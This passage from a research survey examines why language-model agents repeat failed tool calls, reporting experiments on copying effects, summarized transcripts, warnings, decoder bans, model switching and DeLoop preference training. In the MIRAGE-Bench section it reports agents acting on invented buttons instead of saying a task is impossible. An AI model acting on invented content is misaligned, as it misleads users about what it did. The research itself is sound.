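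A model may repeat a failed call because it copies text already in the transcript, or because the failure changed nothing and left it with nothing new to respond to. It may also lack a tool that can do the job, or have reason to expect a second try to work. Forgetting can contribute when a harness summarizes old steps, but Chen and colleagues found that loops persist even when the summaries are designed to keep past actions.

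### Measuring the effect of a recorded failure

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured copying directly in small models. Most of the tests used a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and a calendar. Gumaan took correct calls and broke each one in a known way. For example, `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')` fails because the argument should be called `name`.

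The test compares how likely the model is to write this exact call before the attempt and after the harness has recorded the attempt and its error. The corrective gain $G$ is the fall in the logarithm of that probability:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi\bigl(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{fail}})\bigr)$$

$C$ is the transcript before the attempt, $a$ is the failed call, $o_{\text{fail}}$ is the error message and $\oplus$ again means appending. A positive gain means that the record makes the failed call less likely, which is what a harness designer wants, and a negative gain means that it makes the call more likely.

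Recording a failure adds both the text of the call and the information that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral observation, "Call recorded.", written here as $o_{\text{neutral}}$:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi\bigl(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neutral}})\bigr) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \log \pi\bigl(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{fail}})\bigr) - \log \pi\bigl(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neutral}})\bigr)$$

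The copying term is the effect of having the call in the transcript at all, and the meaning term is the extra effect of reporting that it failed. Their sum is $-G$, where $G$ is the gain. For the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, the copying term was 21.69 nats and the meaning term 2.23 nats, so the gain was −23.92 nats. Each nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

### Results for six small models

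The gain was negative for all six models Gumaan tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives two measures that are easier to interpret. One is the probability of the failed call when the only candidates are that call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The other is how often greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, reproduces the failed call exactly.

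| Model | Probability of failed call, before | After | Exact greedy repeats, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0% | 27% |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0% | 19% |

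Almost all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. In the other three, the record made the failed call much more likely, but the model would still nearly always have written something else. The average change of −17.38 nats means the call became about 35 million times as likely, so the starting probabilities must have been tiny.

Copying accounted for 83% of the effect on average. The error message slightly increased repetition, perhaps because it mentioned the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tests, three of the models had to repair short Python programs, and the error messages made them slightly less likely to repeat the failed program. Copying had a far larger effect than the error messages in both settings.

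Copying raised the probability of the failed call more than that of the correct call. The correct call's log-probability rose by 4.30 nats because it shares most of its text with the failed call, but the failed call's rose by about 13 nats more.

Gumaan also varied how the harness reported the failure, and found that the number of copies of the failed call in the transcript mattered more than the explanation. Neither shortening the error message nor adding a hint about the right argument made a clear difference. Quoting the failed call inside the message made a repeat more likely by 0.71 nats, and recording the same failure twice made it more likely by 3.33 nats.

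### Mistakes the model would make itself

A limitation is that the models were unlikely to make these mistakes by themselves. The zeros in the table show that greedy decoding never produced the broken calls before the attempt. In a real run, by contrast, the failed call is one the model has just written.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, examined this difference in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, using eight models of the same sizes. For a fixed set of wrong moves, the record again made repetition more likely on average, but the effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat the move. The effect was clear for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost the game.

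The result depended on how likely the move was before it failed. The table shows how often greedy decoding chose it.

| Probability of the move before it failed | Before the attempt | After the move and its failure | After a description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Writing the move into the transcript pulled its probability towards a middle level, raising low probabilities and lowering high ones. The mistakes an agent actually makes tend to be moves it was already likely to make, so the standard transcript reduces repeats but still leaves many. Gumaan did this analysis after seeing the results and did not repeat it for tool calls, so the finding is less certain for them.

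The games study also traced the effect through the training of one model, OLMo 2 1B. The base model, trained only to predict text, already showed the effect, which is consistent with copying as a cause. Supervised training changed the effect little, but most of it disappeared when the developers later trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Four remedies

If the text of the failed call causes the repetition, a harness can remove it from the transcript or prevent the model from writing it again. Gumaan tested both, along with a written instruction and a clean retry.

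- **A description.** The harness replaces the failed call with a short note giving the attempt number, the tool and the type of error. It writes the note from its own error codes, without another model call.
- **A decoder ban.** As the model writes, the harness blocks the last token of any call that has already failed. It can't block the first token, because the corrected call often begins the same way.
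- **An instruction.** The system prompt tells the model not to repeat a failed call and to change it before trying again.
- **Deletion.** The harness removes the failed attempt and lets the model try again from the earlier transcript.

In the fixed tests, the description removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the attempt had failed worked at least as well on the two models Gumaan tried it with, so the benefit came from leaving out the call. The "do not repeat" instruction changed the log-probability by only 0.07 nats, which is within the margin of error.

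Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. A run counted as ending in a loop if it used up its steps and repeated an action.

| What the harness did | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the failed call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Added the instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
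| Used a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept the call, with a decoder ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used a description and a ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed call made repetition much worse because it restored the transcript that had produced the call. With greedy decoding, the same transcript produces the same call again. If an agent makes the same failing call five times, four of those calls are repeats, so a repeat rate of 80% is close to the highest possible in runs this short. Random sampling would vary the calls and might make deletion less harmful.

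The deletion result also shows that a model can repeat a call without copying it. The failed call was no longer in the transcript, but the model wrote it again because the task and earlier steps still led to it.

The decoder ban reduced repeats more than any other single change, but it didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In one run, the model tried to save a converted distance with `write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`. The tool rejected the expression `str(54.6806)`, and the model made the same call four more times. With the ban, the model varied the call by adding pieces of the error message as an extra argument, but it never fixed the faulty expression.

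Another reason success didn't rise is that 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose instead of the call the harness required, and changing the record of a failed call can't fix that.

Only the instruction raised task success, by 17 percentage points (four of 24 tasks). With so few tasks, its effect on repeats was too uncertain to measure. Gumaan suggests that the instruction may have made the model more careful overall, but the experiment can't test this. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for either claiming that the instruction prevents repetition or advising developers to leave it out.

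The games study repeated some of these tests with two models. Repeats made up 72% of failed moves with the standard transcript, 71% with the instruction, 75% with a description and 94% after deletion. A ban cut this share to 3%, but the share of all moves that were illegal fell only from 81% to 79%, because the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another.

### Copying in larger models

In Gumaan's office tests, the effect was weaker in larger models. Within the SmolLM2 family, the gain went from −23.92 at 135 million parameters to −18.62 at 360 million and −13.91 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan rightly rejects the line as a prediction, because even the lowest estimate is more than ten times the size of the largest model tested.

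Errors in their transcripts affect larger models too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and that increasing model size didn't solve the problem. This result applies to large models that answer without extended reasoning. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions after being shown wrong answers. More than 75% of their incorrect choices repeated a mistake they had just seen.

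A model can recognize an error and still be influenced by it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models tried to solve a number puzzle after reading a faulty solution to it. When they correctly judged the solution wrong, models in the Nemotron family partly recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without seeing a faulty solution.

These studies are about wrong answers, so they show that earlier errors can influence a larger model but not that it will repeat a failed tool call. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to the agent loop. They collected runs on simulated websites in which an agent kept repeating an invalid action, and saved each history up to the third or sixth repetition. They then asked other models to continue each history with one more action. A separate model, o4-mini, judged whether that action continued the loop.

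| Model | Continued the loop |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% |

The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did only slightly better than the 7-billion version, and a Llama model of nearly the same size did much worse than either, so size alone doesn't prevent repetition. But all these models are now old, and the test had no neutral version of the history, so we can't tell copying from other causes. The histories came from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, so most models in the table were continuing another model's mistake.

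More recent evidence suggests that copying alone is a poor explanation for current models. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan, such as a week of meals. They edited the record so that the agent's call appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong value in the plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over.

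After this edit, the share of the next few entries that the models got right fell from 50% to 44%, though it should have risen if the models mainly copied values from the transcript. When the researchers instead kept the error in the record and added a note with the correct value, the share rose to 66%. This may be because the edited record implied that nothing remained to be done, whereas the note showed that the plan was still wrong. The results of a follow-up experiment were consistent with models using the record to see where work remains, but also with other explanations, such as models shifting effort between entries because their steps were limited. Both experiments concern values in a plan, so they are only indirect evidence about repeated calls.

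### When a failed call changes nothing

Many failed calls leave the environment looking as it did before. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) suggests that this encourages loops because the model receives no new information that might lead it to another action.

The experiments used a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox, which has four movable parts that can block one another. The agent has to discover which parts block which and move them in the right order within 20 steps. In a physical version with a robot arm, OpenAI's o1 solved 80% of trials whether it received ordinary camera images or an exact description of each part's position. It took 11 steps with images and 15 with the description, even though it misread the result of a move far more often with images.

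With only ten trials for each type of input, this could be chance, so Zenkri and Brock tested the idea in a simulation with GPT-4o. With a set probability, they told the model the opposite of a move's true outcome, without changing the puzzle. When all reports were accurate, the model succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). When 40% were false, it succeeded in roughly 20 of 30, about 2.85 times as many. At higher rates of false reports, success fell again.

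Loops were also less common with the false reports. The study defines a loop as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when reports were accurate, and the rate was about 26% lower when 40% of reports were false. Trials with loops were less likely to succeed.

An improvement from 7 to about 20 successes is probably not chance, but the link with loops is only a correlation. False reports change both the transcript and what the model can infer about the puzzle, and either change could lead it to try other moves. Both models came from OpenAI and were already out of date, as Zenkri and Brock acknowledge.

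An unchanged environment could explain the result of deleting failed attempts, where an identical transcript led to an identical call. It can't explain Gumaan's copying measurements, because only the transcript changed between versions. An unchanged environment and copying can also act together, since a failed call that changes nothing gives the model little new information and adds another copy of the call to the transcript.

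### When no available tool can do the job

An agent may also repeat a call because it has no better option. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent looking for an order dated 19 April 2023 clicked a button numbered 1492 three times, although the page had no such button. In its thoughts, the agent planned to go to page 2 with the first click, back to page 1 with the second, and to page 2 again with the third.

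This agent could have made progress by using a real button, which some models chose. In a separate part of the benchmark, the user's goal was impossible on the website. There, the models that completed the full test acted on something invented, such as a button that wasn't there, 41% to 65% of the time, instead of reporting that the task was impossible or continuing to look. The test required only one action, so it doesn't measure how often such agents then repeat themselves.

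In the simulated office, a correct call was always available, so a missing tool can't explain the results. Some broken calls misspelt the tool's name, such as `find_contacts` for `find_contact`, and the record made those more likely too. But if no tool can do the job, preventing copying will at best make the agent fail in different ways. The agent also needs a permitted way to report that it can't finish.

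### When a second try might work

Repeating a failed call is sensible if the fault was temporary, but a model may also repeat one because it is too confident that its action is right. *TIDE* (2026), a study of whether agents improve as they work, found that loops were associated with overconfidence and that larger models adapted better. The association doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loops, since a hard task could produce both.

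Pakhomov and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a set of simulated everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it had successfully changed a database. They then kept the recorded call the same but independently varied whether the observation reported success or failure and whether the change was really in the database. Another run continued from that point, and the table shows how often it sent the same request again.

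| Observation | Change in the database? | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | 4.6% | 16.2% |
| Failure | Yes | 53.1% | 16.2% |
| Success | No | 54.6% | 50.8% |
| Failure | No | 90.8% | 46.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was much more likely to repeat a call when told it had failed, whether or not the change was present in the apps. Copying can't explain the difference, because the transcript contained the same call each time. According to the failure message, the operation had not taken effect and no data had changed, which gave the model a good reason to retry. The message made no detectable difference for GPT-5.5. Both models repeated the request far more often when the change was missing, so they were also responding to what they found in the apps.

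These repeats were often useful. When the change was missing, the two models together completed 45% of tasks after a truthful failure message and 28% after a false report of success. A negative corrective gain is therefore not always a fault, but it was in the simulated office, because a call with a wrong argument fails every time.

The experiment doesn't show that large models never copy, because every version of the transcript contained the call. It also doesn't test a message that a retry is pointless. But it is better evidence that the strongest models are responding to the reported failure than the tests of small models are that the strongest models are copying.

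A false failure message can also lead a model to repeat a call that worked. In tasks where the original call had added a database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact duplicate in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The harness should therefore not report that nothing changed unless it has checked.

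## Do warnings, blocking or training stop the repetition?

Designers can judge a remedy for repeated calls by how many repeats it prevents, how much overhead it adds, and whether the agent solves more tasks. A remedy can improve one of these measures without improving the others. In Gumaan's small office test, banning repeated calls at the decoder stopped most repeats but did not change the agent's success rate.

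Chen and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They ran Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks, testing one remedy at a time. Their standard harness summarized old parts of the transcript, which made repetition more common.

### How summarizing leads to loops

When the transcript passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and the model wrote a summary to replace the rest. Qwen3-8B's loop rate was 29.0% with the full transcript and 57.3% with summaries. Lowering the threshold to 2,048 tokens raised it to 64.7%.

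The effect varied by model. For the Gemini models, the table covers only tasks long enough to trigger a summary, because longer runs loop more often anyway.

| Model | Loop rate, full transcript (%) | Loop rate, summarized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5 | 65.5 |
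| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1 | 61.9 |

To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 transcripts that already contained a summary and made two versions of each, one with the record of the agent's latest call and its result and one without. Qwen3-8B immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The wording of the record mattered little. At 150 points where an agent had looped, the model repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with neither.

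This is consistent with Gumaan's results. Recording a failure there mainly encouraged calls the model was unlikely to make, but Qwen3-8B had chosen the CodeGym calls itself.

Missing records explain only some of the loops. In 25.2% of the summarized runs, the agent repeated a call whose verbatim record was still in the transcript, which is close to the loop rate with the full transcript. In another 32.1%, every call it repeated had already gone into a summary, so these runs account for the increase in the loop rate.

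Summaries that explicitly listed past actions didn't solve the problem, with loop rates of 52.0% to 62.7%. When the harness retrieved old steps from a memory, the loop rate was 42.7%. Cutting whole rounds out of the transcript instead of summarizing them gave the lowest loop rate among the alternatives, 37.0%. This method solved 28.3% of tasks and used 26,000 tokens per task, compared with 25.1% and 23,900 for ordinary summaries. But it shortened the transcript in only 44% of runs, compared with 97% for ordinary summaries, so the agent more often kept its full record.

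Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found a similar effect in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They stopped MiniMax-M3 runs at 590 points where the harness was about to write a summary. From each point, they let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the recent transcript intact or the new summary. The summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed calls per 100 first actions than the transcript did. Exact repeats rose by 3 per 100 at the first action and by more at the second. The agent may first have run into errors because it had lost track of its progress, then repeated earlier calls to recover the information.

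Min and colleagues propose a remedy, *TRACE*, that changes the instructions for writing summaries. It scores alternative summaries by how many extra blocked or repeated calls follow each one, and another model uses the resulting preferences to rewrite the instructions. With the revised instructions, agents succeeded more often than with other summarizing methods and took about as many steps as in runs with the full transcript.

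Summaries can also make success less reliable. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 each attempted the same tasks three times. With tighter limits on the transcript, the agents only sometimes solved tasks they had solved every time with looser ones, and they took more steps.

### Do loops cause failures?

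Runs with loops fail more often. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68%. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen and Gemini models in this way, and on average the models failed 59.5% of looping runs and 33.4% of the others.

These figures don't show that the loops caused the failures. Agents are more likely to fail hard tasks, which also take more steps and so give them more chances to repeat a call. Qwen3-8B's looping runs were 10.5 calls longer on average. An agent may also repeat a call because it already can't find a useful next step, in which case the loop is a symptom of the failure.

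A better test is to prevent the loops and see whether success rises. If loops caused the whole 17-point difference for Qwen3-8B, preventing them should raise its overall success by about 10 points, because 57% of its runs contained one. Two of the remedies below cut executed loops to about 6% of runs, but success rose by less than one point, so loops probably cause few of the failures at this model size. Loops may do more harm in larger models, where one of these remedies raised success by about seven points.

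### Blocking, reflection and reminders

Chen and colleagues tested several remedies that leave the model's weights unchanged. All the runs in this table used summaries.

| Remedy | Loop rate (%) | Steps per task | Tokens per task (thousands) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 15.00 | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Block exact duplicates | 46.7 | 14.71 | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| Make the model criticize its own work | 55.3 | 14.62 | 24.1 | 24.3 |
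| Remind the model that it is stuck | 58.7 | 14.85 | 23.2 | 23.7 |
| End the run | 57.3 | 13.08 | 21.6 | 21.7 |
| Sample more randomly | 63.3 | 16.99 | 18.5 | 29.3 |
| Penalize repeated tokens | 65.7 | 16.85 | 14.7 | 29.0 |

With 300 tasks, a success rate near 25% has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so none of these remedies clearly changed the success rate.

The blocker refused to run a call the agent had already made, and returned the earlier result with a warning. The loop rate was 46.7% when refused calls were included, but 5.7% among calls that ran. A blocker can therefore prevent most duplicate executions, which is valuable when each one costs money or changes something.

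However, the blocker didn't stop the model from proposing repeated calls. The model proposed at least one in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. It had to write each refused call in full, so blocking saved no tokens. Blocking may also have withheld useful information, because some repeated calls in CodeGym return a new result.

The loop rate is a poor measure of how well reflection, reminders and ending the run work, because the harness applied them only after a detector had found the agent stuck, when the run would normally already count as looping. Steps per task are a better measure. Reflection and reminders barely reduced them, so they probably didn't help the agent escape much sooner. Ending the run saved 13% of the steps, but the success rate was lower, which suggests that some of the stopped agents might have recovered.

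Random sampling and the token penalty had more loops but also the two highest success rates in this table. Their gains of about four points in success could be chance, but a designer who chose a remedy by loop rate alone would have rejected both settings.

### Warnings in two working harnesses

A warning worked much better in *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a system that analyses DNA from wild populations. The harness divides the work into 16 stages, such as trimming the raw data and aligning it to a reference genome. A 30-billion-parameter model runs each stage, with a separate transcript and up to 200 tool calls per stage. If the model keeps making an identical call, the harness tells it to stop using tools and write the stage's required summary.

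The warning appeared 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent continued to the limit. After the loop ended, eight of the 12 stages succeeded and four failed. Three of the failures were in the stage that builds a catalogue of genetic variants, which failed every time the warning ended a loop there.

This warning may have worked well because it asked the model to finish, whereas an agent in the middle of a CodeGym task usually has to find another useful call. Guo and colleagues attribute the loops to the model failing to recognize that its task is complete. In that case, telling the model to write the summary gives it something useful to do. The instruction can't repair a stage whose output is missing or wrong.

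The test included no real runs with the warning turned off, so some of the 12 loops might have ended anyway. Guo and colleagues did run a controlled test, but with a simulated model programmed to repeat until it received a warning. Its success shows that the harness delivers the warning correctly, but not how real models respond. The researchers also didn't measure how many calls or tokens the warnings saved.

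*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) compared agents that received one of four warnings with an unassisted agent. Three models each tried to fix 90 software bugs in Python, C++ and Java under all five conditions, making 1,350 runs. In the warning conditions, the harness added a warning to the observation after three identical calls in a row. The simplest warning named the tool and stated that the agent had called it with the same arguments in three consecutive steps. The others added general advice, put the reminder and the tool's result in a JSON object, or included specific advice from a second model.

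The table counts a change as lasting if the agent took a different action next and didn't start another series of identical calls later in the run.

| Warning | Times triggered by identical calls | Lasting changes | Bugs fixed, of 270 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 101 |
| Simple reminder | 16 | 4 | 105 |
| Reminder with general advice | 27 | 6 | 104 |
| Reminder in a JSON object | 68 | 4 | 99 |
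| Advice from a second model | 53 | 6 | 103 |

The agent switched to a different action immediately after 80 of the 164 warnings, but it later went back to repeating itself after 60 of those. Only 20 warnings, or 12%, led to a lasting change. The table is weak evidence for choosing between the warnings, because all 164 occurred in 34 runs and a single stuck agent could trigger many of them.

Identical calls triggered warnings in only about 3% of the assisted runs, so stopping them could hardly have changed the number of bugs fixed. The harness also warned about other patterns, such as similar behaviour over many steps, which it detected in more than half of the assisted runs, but the number of fixes still differed from the unassisted total by no more than four. Token use fell in some settings and rose in others, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

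Agents may also recover without help. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed its next call in all three cases where it had made two identical calls in a row and received no warning. When it was warned, it changed its next call in 19 of 26 cases. These samples are too small to show that warnings did harm, but Yang and colleagues decided to wait for a third identical call before intervening.

A poorly timed warning can interrupt a sensible recovery. In one pilot task, the software needed for testing was missing. The unassisted agent installed it. An agent that received a warning after the error tried to write alternative code and installed the software only after more failures.

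Warnings seemed to work better when a tool kept producing the same error and the agent had changed nothing in between. Another model judged 110 of the 154 warnings about this pattern to be justified, and found a meaningful correction after 100 of those 110. However, it examined at most three steps after each warning, and there was no comparison to show how many agents would have corrected themselves without one.

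### Switching to a stronger model

Both blocking and warning leave the next action to the same model. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that briefly hands control to another model. Most actions came from Jev, a fast model that scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing text. The harness recorded each action with a description of the agent's situation. When Jev proposed an action that it had already taken twice in the same situation, the harness discarded the proposal and let a language model choose up to two actions before returning control to Jev.

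In one household game, the agent had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When Jev proposed examining the microwave for the third time, the language model took over, opened the door and removed the tomato. Jev then finished the task at step 34. Without help, Jev used all 100 steps and failed.

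The main tests used 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 100 navigation tasks from MapReader and 100 cooking games. Yu and colleagues also tested a blocker that replaced each repeated action with Jev's next-best choice. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last two rows are averages over seven language models.

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
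| Jev alone | 77.6 | 39.0 | 54.0 |
| Jev, with repeats blocked | 88.8 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Jev, with brief help from a language model | 98.6 | 99.1 | 84.1 |
| A language model throughout | 98.8 | 99.7 | 94.3 |

Blocking helped here, unlike on CodeGym, perhaps because the harness immediately substituted another permitted action. Switching models helped considerably more, even though it left more repeats. On MapReader, Jev alone took 5,462 actions beyond the repeat limit. Blocking cut this to 42, and switching to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cut it to 282. Yet the agent solved 97% of tasks with switching and 62% with blocking, so choosing an action that made progress was more useful than just ending the loop.

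The timing of the help mattered as well as its amount. In a separate test with the language model GLM-5.3, the harness called the model either when the agent looped or at random, with nearly the same number of language-model actions. The agent solved 99% of MapReader tasks with help during loops and 74% with random help. In cooking, the rates were 86% and 75%. Random help lasted one action at a time, while help during loops lasted up to two, so part of the difference may come from longer help.

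Switching cost 31% to 71% less on average than using a language model throughout, depending on the benchmark. It cost three to eleven times as much on average as using Jev alone, but a cheap language model could remove most of that difference. On ALFWorld, a task cost about $0.0074 with either Jev alone or Jev combined with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Switching after a loop can't undo an earlier mistake. GPT-6-Astra won all 100 cooking games when it chose every action, but only 83 when it helped Jev. In each of the other 17, Jev had taken an irreversible action that lost the game. A harness needs a separate check before such actions, because they may happen before any loop starts.

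The results may not fully apply to a ReAct agent, because Jev writes no reasoning and the language models could solve nearly all the ALFWorld and MapReader tasks by themselves. If the main model is one of the strongest available, there may also be no better model to call.

### Training on the agent's own loops

Chen and colleagues changed the model itself. Their method, DeLoop, uses a loop as an example of what not to do and the agent's later escape as an example of what to do. It works as follows:

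1. Run the agent on training tasks, with the harness summarizing the transcript as usual.
2. Find each unproductive repeat by comparing calls and observations.
3. Look further along the same run for the first different call that is not itself an unproductive repeat.
4. Pair the two calls with the transcript from just before the repeat.
5. Train the model to prefer the later call to the repeat in that situation.

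In the CodeGym task about clusters of servers, the rejected call searches again for an unvisited server. The preferred call marks the server as visited, which the agent did later in the run. A loop that the agent never escapes produces no pair. Building the pairs doesn't require knowing whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of them came from runs that failed.

For the last step, Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimization, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The loss for one pair is

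$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

- $x$ is the transcript just before the repeated call.
- $y^+$ is the preferred call, and $y^-$ is the repeated call.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ after $x$.
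- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the original model whose weights stay fixed.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that scales the comparison with the original model. It was 0.05 here.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred call more likely relative to the repeat.

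In one training run, the average log-probability of the repeated calls fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred calls fell only from −44.0 to −51.1. The expression in brackets is then $0.05 \times (-7.1 + 92.0) \approx 4.25$, which gives a loss of about 0.014. Most of the change came from making the repeated calls less likely. The preferred calls also became less likely, so the model didn't simply memorize them.

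Both the preferred calls and the rejected repeats mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the preferred calls, the loop rate was 37.7%. It was 41.9% when they kept the repeats as rejected examples but paired them with random earlier actions. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each unproductive repeat came closer to DeLoop, with a loop rate of 15.0%.

### What the training changed

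DeLoop reduced loops and steps in all the models below, which Chen and colleagues trained on pairs from their own runs. Each cell shows the results before and after training, both with summaries on.

| Model | Loop rate (%) | Steps per task | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 → 6.1 | 15.00 → 4.67 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 → 12.3 | 15.28 → 8.18 | 45.1 → 52.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5 → 12.9 | 13.54 → 8.82 | 37.7 → 44.8 |
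| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7 → 26.0 | 19.15 → 14.95 | 49.7 → 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 → 2.0 | 17.51 → 5.72 | 17.8 → 19.4 |

Qwen3-8B also used 47% fewer tokens per task, but its success rate hardly changed. The success rates of the two larger Qwen3 models rose by about seven percentage points, recovering most of what they had lost to summarizing. Unlike the blocker, the training changed which calls the model proposed. The share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made fell from 69.8% to 13.6%. Adding the blocker to the trained model lowered the rate of executed loops further, to 1.3%.

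An agent that stops sooner has fewer chances to loop, so a lower loop rate doesn't by itself show better judgment. Chen and colleagues express this as a limit. Suppose that each working call after the first summary has a probability of at least $\delta$ of being an unproductive repeat, and that the agent makes at most $\varepsilon$ unproductive repeats per task on average. The expected number of working calls $W$ after the summary then satisfies

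$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If a quarter of such calls are repeats and the agent is limited to an average of 0.5 repeats per task, it can average at most two such calls per task. To make more calls without more repeats, it has to get better at recognizing what it has already done.

DeLoop seems to have made the model both repeat itself less and stop sooner. Among runs that reached steps 5 to 9, unproductive repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of those steps, so shorter runs can't explain the whole improvement. When Chen and colleagues tested the model at points where an agent had looped, it also submitted a final answer more often, 24.0% of the time compared with 3.6% before training.

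These early answers did not reduce accuracy. On 164 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It was right in 30.1% of those runs, the same share as the original agent, which took 13.0 steps on the same tasks. Training with a higher learning rate cut the loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.60 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

The training made the model much more selective about repeating calls, but it also reduced useful repeats. Unproductive repeats fell from 24.9% to 2.5% of steps, and repeats that returned something new fell from 10.6% to 5.8%.

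### Transfer to other tasks

To make the training more general, Chen and colleagues added 4,635 pairs from household and computer terminal tasks. On CodeGym, this version of Qwen3-8B had a loop rate of 10.1% and solved 30.3% of the tasks, about five percentage points more than the original. Its results in other environments were less consistent.

| Environment | Loop rate, before → after (%) | Tasks solved, before → after (%) |
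|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2 → 27.6 | 37.3 → 38.1 |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0 → 73.5 | 43.9 → 45.5 |
| AppWorld | 73.7 → 40.9 | 7.0 → 5.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5 → 83.5 | 3.5 → 1.5 |

The first two environments provided some of the training pairs, although the test games were new. In AppWorld and ScienceWorld, which provided none, loops became less common but success fell slightly. The original model solved so few of those tasks that the results are weak evidence of how training affects success. ScienceWorld's loop rate was still above 80% after training, so the effect there was limited.

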